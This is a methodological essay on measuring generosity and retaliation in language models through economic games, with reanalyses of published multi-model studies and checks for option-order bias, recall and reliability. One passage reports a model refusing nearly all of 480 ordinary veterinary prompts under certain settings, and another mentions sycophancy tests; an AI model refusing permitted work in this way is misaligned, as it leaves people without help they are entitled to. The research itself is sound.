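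In the ultimatum game, the unfairness of an offer and the points the responder loses by rejecting it change together, and a schedule cannot separate them. If the responder rejects an offer of 10, it loses 10 points and the proposer loses 90. If it rejects an offer of 40, it loses 40 and the proposer loses only 60. A model that rejects the first offer and accepts the second may be reacting to the unfairness or to its own loss. In the theft game, the researcher can vary the two independently.

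Each punishment game also needs a control with no provocation. In each of six games, Claessens and colleagues asked participants whether they would punish a player who had stolen and one who had done nothing. Some people paid to punish in all twelve cases. Without the control, they would have looked like the most determined enforcers of fairness in the sample. A language model that misreads the instructions, or tends to choose action over inaction, could be mistaken for an enforcer of fairness in the same way.

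The score for each game is the rate of punishment after a provocation minus the rate in the control. This is also a difference score, so it cannot exceed the rate of punishment after a provocation. That limit is not a problem here because it is itself a measure of punishment, so the arithmetic does not link the score to generosity.

Each game should have its own control trials. If a researcher subtracted one shared control rate from several scores, any error in that rate would shift them all in the same direction and make them correlate. The control rates are also worth reporting, because a model that punishes everybody and a model that punishes nobody both score zero.

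Teo's experiments with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, show that punishment of cooperators needs its own score. After each round of a public goods game, the models could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. The versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished players more when they contributed more. In the 3-billion version, contributions made almost no difference to punishment. Only the largest version, with 32 billion, mainly punished low contributors.

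Teo described the same option in four ways (as punishment, deductions, fees and points) and concluded that the wording did not explain whom the models targeted. A total punishment score would therefore fail to distinguish models that punish free-riders from models that punish contributors.

The last remedy is to vary the price of punishing. Li and Shirado charged 1 point for every 5 points removed, and at that price GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all punished as third parties in at least 95 of 100 trials. A higher price might separate the models. Price also matters to people. Among Claessens and colleagues' participants who never punished, 72% said they would have if it had been free.

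Varying the price of punishment also helps to reveal motives. After a theft of 20, the model has 80 points and the thief has 120. Paying 10 points to remove 10 leaves them with 70 and 110. The gap is still 40, so punishing at this price cannot be an attempt to reduce it. Paying 10 to remove 30 narrows the gap to 20, and paying 10 to remove 50 closes it. A model that punishes only at these two lower prices may be trying to equalise payoffs, or it may just punish more readily when punishment is cheaper.

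*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support for varying the price. The researchers tested 7,100 people under 360 combinations of rules, in which each coin spent on punishment removed between 1 and 4 coins. In the more precise of their two sets of experiments, allowing punishment cut a measure of group earnings by 44% under some rules and raised it by 29% under others. These results are for groups, and whether players could communicate predicted them better than any other rule, but they are a good reason to distrust findings from a single set of payoffs.

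### Why questionnaires cannot replace games

Asking each model how generous or vengeful it is could save a researcher a lot of effort. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers predict behaviour. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) two standard psychological questionnaires. One measures five broad personality traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism, and the other measures self-regulation. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times under each combination of three system prompts and three randomness settings.

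The same models then did tasks adapted from psychology. One measured risk-taking by having them choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. Another measured sycophancy by having them answer a moral dilemma, then showing it to them again with a user's contrary opinion attached. Other tasks covered social bias and whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. For each pairing of a trait with a task, Han and colleagues checked whether the relationship ran in the direction expected from research on people.

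Only about 24% of the relationships between questionnaire answers and behaviour were statistically significant, but chance would produce about 5%, so the questionnaires carried some information about behaviour. Of the significant relationships, 52% ran in the direction found in humans, where guessing would give 50%. A researcher who relied on the human findings to interpret a model's answers would therefore have been wrong about half the time. Qwen3-235B was the only model whose relationships matched the human ones clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

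Instruction tuning had also made most of the questionnaire scores more stable under repetition and more strongly related to one another. A set of self-reports could therefore pass the usual consistency checks, and even produce clear factors, while predicting little about how the models behave.

Han and colleagues also told models to act as agreeable characters. This raised self-reported agreeableness so much that it could easily be used to tell which answers came from the persona, with a standardised coefficient of 3.95 in a logistic regression. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03. With other wordings of the persona prompt, it reached at most 0.32, still a small fraction of the effect on self-reports.

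None of these tasks involved giving or punishing, and none of the models was a reasoning model, so a well-designed questionnaire about generosity might still predict how much a model gives in a dictator game. Testing that would require running the games. People's self-reports have matched their behaviour somewhat better. Claessens and colleagues asked participants why they had punished, and the answers matched the behaviour of those who enforced norms, equalised payoffs or never punished, though not clearly that of people seeking revenge.

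A game forces a model to make a trade-off, even though the points in the prompt are no more real to it than the boxes on a questionnaire. On a questionnaire, a model can agree strongly both that it is generous and that it looks after its own interests, but in a game it cannot both keep 100 points and give them away.

### A worked scoring sheet

Suppose a researcher runs the battery on an invented model called Kestrel. In the dictator game, it gives 30 of its 100 points when each is worth 1 to the recipient, 40 when each is worth 2 and 50 when each is worth 3. The average is 40, so its dictator score is 0.40. It contributes 60 of its 100 points to the public good, for a score of 0.60, and returns 45 of 150 in the trust game, for a score of 0.30.

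The next table shows how often Kestrel pays to punish in the theft game.

| Points taken | Pay 10 to remove 10 | Pay 10 to remove 30 | Pay 10 to remove 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 20 | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| 40 | 20% | 70% | 90% |

The nine rates after a theft average 40% and the three control rates average 10%, so the score is 0.30. Kestrel punishes more when the theft is larger and when it gives up less to punish. It sometimes removes points from a player who has done nothing, but only when it gives up little to do so.

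In the ultimatum game, Kestrel rejects offers of 10, 20, 30 and 40 at rates of 90%, 60%, 30% and 0%, an average of 45%. It never rejects an even split, which serves as the control. In the free-rider game, it punishes players who contributed less than 50 at an average rate of 50%, those who contributed exactly 50 at 10%, and those who contributed more at 30%. The full sheet looks like this:

| Measure | After provocation | Control | Score |
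|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator giving | – | – | 0.40 |
| Public-goods contribution | – | – | 0.60 |
| Trust-game return | – | – | 0.30 |
| Ultimatum rejection | 45% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Punishing a thief | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Punishing a free-rider | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Third-party punishment | 60% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Punishing cooperators (separate) | 30% | 10% | 0.20 |

The researcher excludes two figures from the retaliation scores, the 0.20 for punishing cooperators and the 10% control rate in the three games with a punishment option. The control rate is recorded as indiscriminate harm. A model that paid to punish half the time, whatever the other player had done, would punish thieves more often than Kestrel does (50% against 40%), but it would score zero for punishing thieves and 50% for indiscriminate harm.

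Kestrel's scores form one row of the data. The researcher should not average them into one generosity score and one retaliation score yet, because the averages would hide whether the scores within each group correlate.

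## Checking that the scores measure a disposition

Kestrel's dictator score of 0.40 is useful only if other reasonable versions of the same prompt would also give about 0.40. If a change of wording could lower it to 0.10, the score depends on the wording as much as on the model. Most of the possible problems are easy to check for, and a researcher should do so before computing any correlations.

### Wording, order and the size of the numbers

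Bin Tareaf (2026) audits these problems broadly in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. The study tests twelve open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on SILICA, a set of games with published human results. Bin Tareaf changed one feature of the set-up at a time and compared each model's behaviour with its behaviour under the standard version.

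Some changes only presented the same information differently, for example by listing two actions in the opposite order or laying out a persona as a table. These affected behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Other changes altered the content, for example by adding a selfish persona, labelling the actions as fair or exploitative, or telling the model to reason step by step. These affected behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons.

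Models can reasonably react to a change of content, so researchers have to keep the content the same for every model. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points.

Effects of re-rendering were rarer, but some were very large. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in Llama 3.1. The audit may also have missed some effects, because most altered versions ran only ten times per model. The counts exclude the dictator, trust and ultimatum games, which had too few runs for a statistical test.

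SILICA's models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, but newer commercial models also favour the first option. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash play a game in which one player wins more by matching the other's choice. When the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action, each model chose the first-listed one in at least 348 of 360 replies. Foster had put each action first in half the prompts, so each action's overall rate was about 50%. A researcher who didn't split the replies by order might have concluded that the models were choosing at random.

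The order of the options could create a spurious punishment factor. If "pay to punish" came first in every game, models that strongly favour the first option would score high on all the punishment games, and the scores would correlate. Subtracting the control rate only partly fixes this, because order bias has the most effect when a model is nearly indifferent, and a model may be nearly indifferent about punishing a thief but not about punishing an innocent player. Foster's design avoids the problem by using twelve versions of each prompt, which label the actions with three pairs of neutral letters, assign each pair both ways round, and list the actions in both orders.

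The answer format can also affect a model's answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested four models on five decisions, four of them from the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games. Replacing a free choice of number with a list of 21 options significantly changed the answers in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision.

Even the scale of the payoffs can change a model's behaviour. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same constant, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Across ten constants from 0.01 to 1,000, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's varied by only 8 percentage points. The largest changes came with the smallest constants, so it is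 sensible to avoid payoffs that are fractions of a point.

For six of the ten pairs of models in that study, cooperation tended to move in opposite directions as the payoffs grew. Such opposite shifts can alter a correlation by changing which models score highest, whereas adding 10 points to every model's score would leave it unchanged.

### Recall and the fixed-offer test

Even if a model gives the same answer every time, that answer may come from published experiments. Human responders in the ultimatum game often reject offers below about a third of the total, and a model that rejects an offer of 20 may be reproducing that result. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about named games in general, because their solutions appear thousands of times in training data. Asking a model whether it recognises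 the game doesn't help much, since in SILICA a model's ability to name the experiment did not predict its behaviour.

Bin Tareaf instead changed the payoffs so that the familiar answer became a mistake. The test begins with the ordinary ultimatum game, and each offer is written into the prompt, as in the battery. Each model played twenty games at each offer of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points out of 100. If a model responds consistently, its rejection rates show a threshold, the highest offer it usually rejects.

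Each model then faced the same offers, but rejecting one now gave the responder 40 points instead of nothing. A responder that wants as many points as possible should reject everything below 40 and accept everything above it. A responder that repeats the human result would still start accepting at about 30. Both would reject offers up to 30 and accept offers above 40, so they would differ only on the offers of 33 and 37.

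| What happened when rejection paid 40 | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold moved to where the payoffs required | 1 | R1-Distill |
| The threshold rose, but only partway | 2 | Qwen3-14B, from 25 to 33 |
| The threshold fell | 2 | Qwen2.5-14B, from 33 to 10 |
| The threshold stayed where it was | 3 | – |
| A threshold appeared for the first time, at 30 | 1 | Qwen3-32B |
| The model had no threshold | 3 | Qwen3-8B, which accepted every offer |

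R1-Distill rejected offers from 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. This may be because it was the only model in the group trained to reason at length, but one model is too few to tell. Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of recall. It accepted offers of 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have given it 40, and its threshold of 30 matches the human result.

The more serious problem for measuring retaliation appears in the ordinary game, where Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 rejected nearly every offer, even though the offers ranged up to an even split. A responder that rejects fair and unfair offers alike isn't punishing unfairness, and may not have understood the game. Yet rejection rates alone would make these two the most retaliatory of the twelve models.

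The battery's control for even splits detects this but not recall. A model that rejects offers up to 30 because it recalls that people do gets the same score as one that rejects them in response to unfair treatment.

Passing the fixed-offer test isn't evidence of retaliation either, since a player who cares only about points would pass it. Failing it is also ambiguous. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points over a guaranteed 40, which Bin Tareaf treats as a failure to respond to the situation. But accepting also leaves the proposer with 90 points, and a very generous responder might choose that. Excluding every model that accepts low offers could therefore remove the most generous models and distort the correlation under study.

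The direction of change is a safer test. A responder who rejects an offer of 10 or 20 when rejection pays nothing should still reject it when rejection pays 40, whether the motive is greed, revenge or a dislike of inequality. Qwen2.5-14B's threshold fell from 33 to 10, so it fails even this weaker test.

### Misread payoffs and missing answers

Some models make strange choices because they have misread the rules. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, with reasoning turned off, on a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or end the game. Each model also answered six questions about who would receive how many points. Most had a better than 97% chance of answering all six correctly, but the chance was below 23% for GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B.

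Misreading the game can even reverse a model's score. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a game in which Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have tried to increase its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were a tenth of their usual size.

Comprehension questions help separate mistakes from preferences. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the models could read the payoffs correctly but still disagreed about whether private gain or safety should come first. An odd choice tells us very little unless the model has understood the payoffs, in which case the choice may reflect a disposition and should stay in the data.

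Refusals cause a different problem, because they depend on settings unrelated to the game. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused none of 480 prompts about veterinary cases when the request included a thinking budget. Under two other settings, it refused between 471 and 479.

Researchers also have to decide how to count replies they cannot use. Han, Huynh and colleagues asked for a new reply up to twice, then recorded a defection if they still had no usable answer. They limited such cases to 2%, which kept the effect small, but a similar rule could distort a test of retaliation more. A model may refuse questions about harming another player more often than questions about sharing points. Counting those refusals as decisions not to punish would make a cautious model look generous and forgiving. Researchers should treat refusals as missing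 data and report their rate. Of twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only four reported how many replies were invalid.

### Reliability across paraphrases

Reliability is the share of a score's variance across units that reappears when a researcher repeats the measurement. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, measured by running the same prompt again, from parallel-forms reliability, measured by running a differently worded prompt with the same meaning.

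Scores can agree closely across repeated runs but be much less reliable across prompts and models. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated data in which language models grade 120 pieces of student writing. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single grade was only 0.74 once differences between prompts and between grading models counted as error.

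In a test of generosity and retaliation, the models are what the researcher wants to tell apart, so differences between them are signal. The error comes from wordings and runs. Adapting Kishore's formula gives

reliability = M / (M + W/w + R/(w × n))

where M is the variance of the models' true averages over all acceptable wordings, W is the variance from wordings that favour some models over others, and R is the variance between runs of the same prompt. The researcher uses w wordings and runs each one n times.

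Suppose M and W are both 100 and R is 400. With one wording and 100 runs, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 100 + 4), or 0.49. A researcher who only repeated that prompt would calculate it as 200 / 204, or 0.98, because the effect of the wording is the same in every run and looks like part of the model's character. Running the prompt a thousand times would still leave the true reliability at about 0.50. Using ten wordings with ten runs of each would raise it to 100 / (100 + 10 + 4), or 0.88, with the same 100 answers per decision as in the original plan for the battery.

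Real models may well have a large W in these games. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, 2026) changed the descriptions of seven economic tasks, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, but kept the payoffs the same. Using a model's choices under some descriptions, they fitted a simple rule that predicted choices from payoffs, then tested it on a new description. It often predicted worse than a rule fitted directly to the new description. The rules carried over better for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

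Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases that differ only in ways irrelevant to the question, and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. If a rewording changes the question, a different score is not evidence of unreliability. For example, Saponara and colleagues measured how models like to divide points, first by asking for the model's own choice and then by asking it to predict a human participant's. GPT-5.4 was self-interested on the first prompt and prosocial on the second, but it was answering a different question each time.

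To estimate reliability without calculating each variance, the researcher can split the ten wordings into two sets of five, average each model's score within each set, and correlate the two averages across models. If the correlation is r, the reliability of all ten wordings together is 2r / (1 + r). In the example above, r would be 0.78 and the reliability would be 0.88.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model pick its most probable next word every time. This removes most of the variation between runs but none of the variation between wordings, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that the resulting answers may not represent how the model normally behaves.

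Researchers also have to measure reliability separately for each score and each kind of unit. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered survey questions as 340 simulated respondents. Reliability over ten repeats of the same prompt ranged from 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one question to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash.

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still have no reliability in this sense. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o said it would accept an offer of $1 in all 100 runs. This is a problem only if every other model does the same, because the scores would then not vary across models and could not be correlated with any other score.

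Scores stuck at 0% or 100% can also hide real differences. The remedy is a wider range of prices or offences, not more repetitions.

### How unreliable scores produce a false dissociation

Unreliable scores make correlations look smaller than they are. If the errors in two scores are unrelated, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose the true correlation between generosity and retaliation is 0.30, and the giving and punishment scores have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The observed correlation would be 0.30 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.20. The researcher would conclude that one trait accounts for 4% of the variance in the other, when the true figure is 9%.

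The punishment scores in this battery are likely to be less reliable than the others, because each is the difference between two rates and contains the errors of both.

Measurement problems can do much more than lower a correlation. Suppose a single norm-following factor drives all the scores, and they would all correlate at 0.64 if measured perfectly. The table shows an extreme case in which the giving scores have a reliability of 0.9 and the punishment scores only 0.1. In the last row, half the variance in each punishment score comes from a tendency to choose the first-listed option, and this tendency is unrelated to giving.

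| Measurement | Giving with giving | Punishment with punishment | Giving with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Unreliable punishment scores | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| The same, with punishment always listed first | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

A careful researcher would notice the problem in the second row, because the punishment scores do not correlate with one another. The third row looks like a dissociation, even though a single factor underlies both giving and punishment. Repeating the same prompts would not expose the error, because the bias towards the first option recurs each time and would give the punishment scores a reliability of at least 0.6.

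Researchers can correct an observed correlation by dividing it by the square root in the formula, which turns the 0.20 above back into 0.30. But the correction needs reliability measured across different wordings of the prompt. If repeated runs of one prompt had given a reliability of 0.98 for the punishment score, the corrected correlation would have been only 0.21.

### Checks to pass before computing a correlation

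The first four checks below apply to each model, and the last three apply to each score. The cut-offs are judgement calls, and a stricter researcher could raise them.

| Check | Pass if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The model states the payoffs of every option correctly at least 95% of the time | Clarify the prompt for all models, or exclude the model |
| Usable replies | At least 98% of replies in every game contain a valid decision | Change the settings for all models, or exclude the model |
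| Option order | The model's score in each two-option game changes by less than 10 points when the options swap places | Exclude the model's score for that game |
| Response to payoffs | The model rejects offers of 10 and 20 at least as often when rejection pays 40 as when it pays nothing, allowing for chance | Exclude the model's ultimatum score |
| Recall | A version with a new story and new numbers puts the models in a similar order (a rank correlation of at least 0.7) | Use the new version, or drop the score |
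| Spread | No more than a third of the models score at the minimum or maximum | Change the price or the size of the offence |
| Reliability | The score has a reliability of at least 0.7 across ten wordings, with half of them listing the options in each order | Add wordings, or drop the score |

The researcher should fix the cut-offs before looking at any correlation between giving and punishment, because exclusions chosen afterwards could produce almost any result. The correlations are also worth reporting with the excluded models put back in, in case the checks removed one type of model more than others.

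The battery would still work without one of its four punishment scores, but it needs all three of its giving scores, so the donation to charity is worth adding from the start as a spare giving score.

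## What studies of several models already show

No study appears to have focused mainly on whether generosity and retaliation are correlated across language models. But several research teams have, for other reasons, given the same models games that measure generosity and games that measure retaliation, and some published enough numbers for a rough answer. The newest models in these datasets, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from early 2026, so the results may not hold for models released since.

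### Ten models in six games

The best starting point is the study by Li and Shirado, who adapted three giving games and three punishment games from the original human study. They tested whether reasoning makes models less cooperative, and did not correlate the games with one another. The version published at EMNLP, a language technology conference, covers ten models: the eight mentioned earlier, plus Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with extended thinking off and on.

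The table shows all sixty scores. The dictator column shows how many points out of 100 the model gave on average, and the ultimatum column shows its average minimum acceptable offer. The other columns show the number of trials out of 100 in which the model cooperated or punished.

| Model | Dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Ultimatum | Second-party | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
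| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95 | 96 | 10.0 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 | 16 | 20 | 6.8 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96 | 100 | 9.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7 | 3 | 2 | 7.6 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3 | 23 | 10.0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 | 0 | 0 | 21.9 | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100 | 99 | 20.1 | 92 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32.1 | 96 | 93 | 22.1 | 74 | 100 |
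| Qwen3-30B | 50.0 | 100 | 64 | 27.5 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 21.2 | 57 | 59 |

The next table shows how the models' ranks correlate between games. Ranks are safer than raw scores here because many scores cluster near 0 or 100.

| | Dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Ultimatum | Second-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.61 | | | | |
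| Public goods | 0.61 | 0.84 | | | |
| Ultimatum | −0.05 | 0.21 | −0.05 | | |
| Second-party | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.31 | |
| Third-party | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The correlations average 0.68 among the giving games, 0.49 among the punishment games and 0.28 between the two groups. In a simple two-factor model, we can estimate the correlation between the factors by dividing the between-group average by the square root of the product of the two within-group averages, which gives 0.28 / √(0.68 × 0.49), or about 0.48. At face value, generosity and retaliation are distinct in these models but more closely related than in people, where the correlation was usually close to zero.

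Ten models are too few to support that conclusion. A rank correlation among ten has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and only the 0.84 between the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game does. The other correlations are unstable. For example, the correlation between cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and second-party punishment is 0.03 among the six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It rises to 0.28 with the two versions of Claude added, and to 0.47 with the two versions of Qwen added as well. Even if all ten models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.47 would run from roughly −0.2 to 0.85.

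The format of the games may also explain part of the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and both games with an explicit punishment option, the model chose between Option A and Option B, and Option A was always the cooperative or punitive choice. A model that tends to pick the first option would therefore look both generous and vengeful. The four correlations between giving and punishment that involve only these games are all between 0.45 and 0.47. The other five, which involve dictator giving or the minimum acceptable offer, average 0.14. Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order of the options in future work.

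That difference might also come from something the two-option games share besides their format. Li and Shirado deliberately left the models unsure whether they would meet the same players again. Even a selfish model might then cooperate and punish strategically, which would make cooperation and punishment correlate without any concern for fairness.

Third-party punishment has a further problem. Seven of the ten models punished in at least 95 trials, so much of the ranking in that column depends on differences of a few trials. The measure would also fail the check on spread proposed earlier, because four models are at the maximum.

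### Reasoning models and their twins

The table has one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model from each developer. The next table subtracts the non-reasoning model's score from the reasoning model's within each pair.

| Developer | Dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Ultimatum | Second-party | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −7.6 | −79 | −76 | −3.2 | −9 | −39 |
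| Google | −17.6 | −93 | −98 | −1.6 | −26 | −19 |
| DeepSeek | −21.2 | −3 | −23 | +11.9 | −11 | +5 |
| Anthropic | −8.9 | −4 | −6 | +2.0 | −18 | +3 |
| Alibaba | −40.1 | −100 | −64 | −6.3 | −39 | −41 |

All fifteen changes in the giving games are negative, and so are all five changes in second-party punishment. If second-party punishment were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of it falling in all five pairs would be 1 in 32. Judging by these columns alone, generosity and retaliation seem to go together, with a single payoff-maximising factor lowering both.

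Across the five developers, however, average cooperation and average punishment are nearly uncorrelated (−0.09). The two DeepSeek models and the two Claude models punished a partner who had given nothing at similar average rates, 84.5% and 83% of trials. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the DeepSeek models cooperated in an average of 1.5% of trials and the Claude models in 98%. OpenAI's models cooperated in an average of 55.5% of trials and punished in only 8.5%.

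If we instead subtract each developer's average from the scores of its two models, the differences that remain correlate at 0.87. That figure is high mainly because both scores fell in every pair. The ordinary correlation across all ten models, 0.18, is a mixture of the two results. (It is lower than the rank correlation of 0.47 because OpenAI's models punish so rarely that they have a large influence on it. Without them it would be 0.59.)

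The two results are compatible, since developers' training might affect generosity and retaliation separately while reasoning reduces both. The correlation across models would then depend on the mix of reasoning and non-reasoning models in the sample. A study of reasoning models alone could find no relationship, while a study that included the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of every model could find a strong one. It would be better to analyse reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, or to report the correlations between and within developers, than to rely on one figure for the whole sample.

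Payoff-maximising also fails to explain the rest of the table. It predicts minimum acceptable offers close to zero, but DeepSeek-R1's minimum averaged 21.9 points, compared with 10.0 for DeepSeek-V3. Claude's minimum rose slightly with extended thinking. Third-party punishment rose in both families, though by only three trials for Claude. The increase in DeepSeek's minimum is too large to be noise. It could reflect a stronger objection to unfairness or better recall of what people do in this game.

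The Claude and Qwen pairs are the cleanest comparisons, because only the thinking setting changes. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models that OpenAI released seven months apart, and they may differ in many other ways. Even in the two cleaner pairs, extended thinking had different effects. It lowered all six of Qwen's scores, and Qwen's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 100% to 0%. In Claude, it barely changed cooperation in that game but cut second-party punishment from 92% to 74%.

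### A much larger set of games

Affonso provides much more data, but it is less suited to this question. The study includes 51,906 trials of 25 models from seven developers, across 38 games. Average cooperation across ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The models at the two ends of that range did not face the same opponents. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played against one another, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. Nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each. The difference in opponents cannot explain the whole gap, because Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 100% of first rounds and GPT-5 Nano in 2.4%, when there were no earlier moves to respond to.

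Average cooperation is also an imperfect measure of generosity. The next table shows how four of the models behaved over ten rounds.

| Model | Average | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The prompts included the number of rounds. Cooperating in round 10, the last, could not bring any later benefit, so it is closer to a gift than cooperating in round 1. Judged by the last round, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 were no more generous than GPT-5 Nano, although their average cooperation rates were more than fifty points higher. Most of their cooperation seems to have depended on possible gains in later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 may have been more generous, but as Affonso acknowledges, it may have failed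 to infer that the last round was different.

Affonso also ran a principal component analysis across the 25 models. The first component explained 24.8% of the variance and the second 10.1%. Affonso interprets them as prosociality and strategic competence. This seems like the right kind of test, but most of the measures in the analysis describe a model's style of play, such as how varied its choices were, how consistent it was and how often it made its most common choice. A model that always gives and one that never gives are equally consistent, so these measures don't distinguish between them.

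The analysis also had far more measures than models. Five measures in each of 38 games would make 190 columns of data for 25 rows, and in a table that size, the first component of random numbers would explain about 8% of the variance. The second component explains not much more than that. It may be even less meaningful than this suggests, because several of the measures are nearly identical and would correlate within a game regardless of the model's traits.

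Affonso comes closest to addressing whether generosity and retaliation are separate traits, suggesting that cooperativeness and aggressiveness in negotiation are independent. The suggestion is based on a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Models demanded between 32% and 51%, however cooperative they were elsewhere. But demanding a large share isn't punishment, and even the evidence about negotiation is thin, because the figures come from games between models, and none of the models that cooperated about 70% of the time played in those games.

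Even the giving measures in this dataset may not agree with one another. Affonso reports each developer's average cooperation rate and its average trust index, which measures how trusting its models were in the trust games. These two averages correlate at 0.09 across the seven developers, but at 0.79 without Meta. Meta's only model in the study, Llama 3.3 70B, rarely cooperated but had a high trust index. In a sample this small, one unusual model can hide or create a strong correlation.

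A better analysis of these data may be possible. Affonso reports releasing every choice from every round, and the 38 games include the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games. The study's measures include the rate at which models rejected ultimatum offers, but a researcher would have to calculate the rate of third-party punishment from the individual choices. Both rates would measure punishment better than the study's "retaliation rate", which only counts defections.

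The reanalysis would still have serious limits:

- Two punishment scores are one too few to estimate a punishment factor on its own.
- Most games lasted ten rounds against the same opponent, so a model could reject a low offer in the hope of a better one next time.
- Responders did not all face the same offers. A model whose opponents usually offered an even split had little reason to reject anything.
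- A frontier model may have met as few as three opponents in the ultimatum game, once each.

The last problem matters most for the models of greatest interest. The sixteen cheaper models have enough trials for a first look, as long as the researcher compares only responses to similar offers.

### Proposers who are also responders

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in both roles of the ultimatum game. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or an AI. They asked for 50 replies for each combination and kept those that were complete and consistent. The table gives each model's average offer and its average stated minimum share for accepting one.

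| Model | Average offer | Minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Among the six models, those that offered more also tended to demand more, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation is not statistically significant with so few models, but it is the strongest sign of a link between generosity and retaliation in any of these studies. It differs from the result of the Leipzig study of people, where offers and rejections belonged to separate factors.

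The offers are also a poor measure of generosity, because they depend on what the proposer expects the other player to reject. A model that assumes most players have a high minimum may offer a lot and also state a high minimum for itself, so this one belief could produce the whole correlation. Consistent with this explanation, Araujo and Uhlig found that many models justified large offers as a way to avoid rejection, and often mentioned fairness only as a means to that end.

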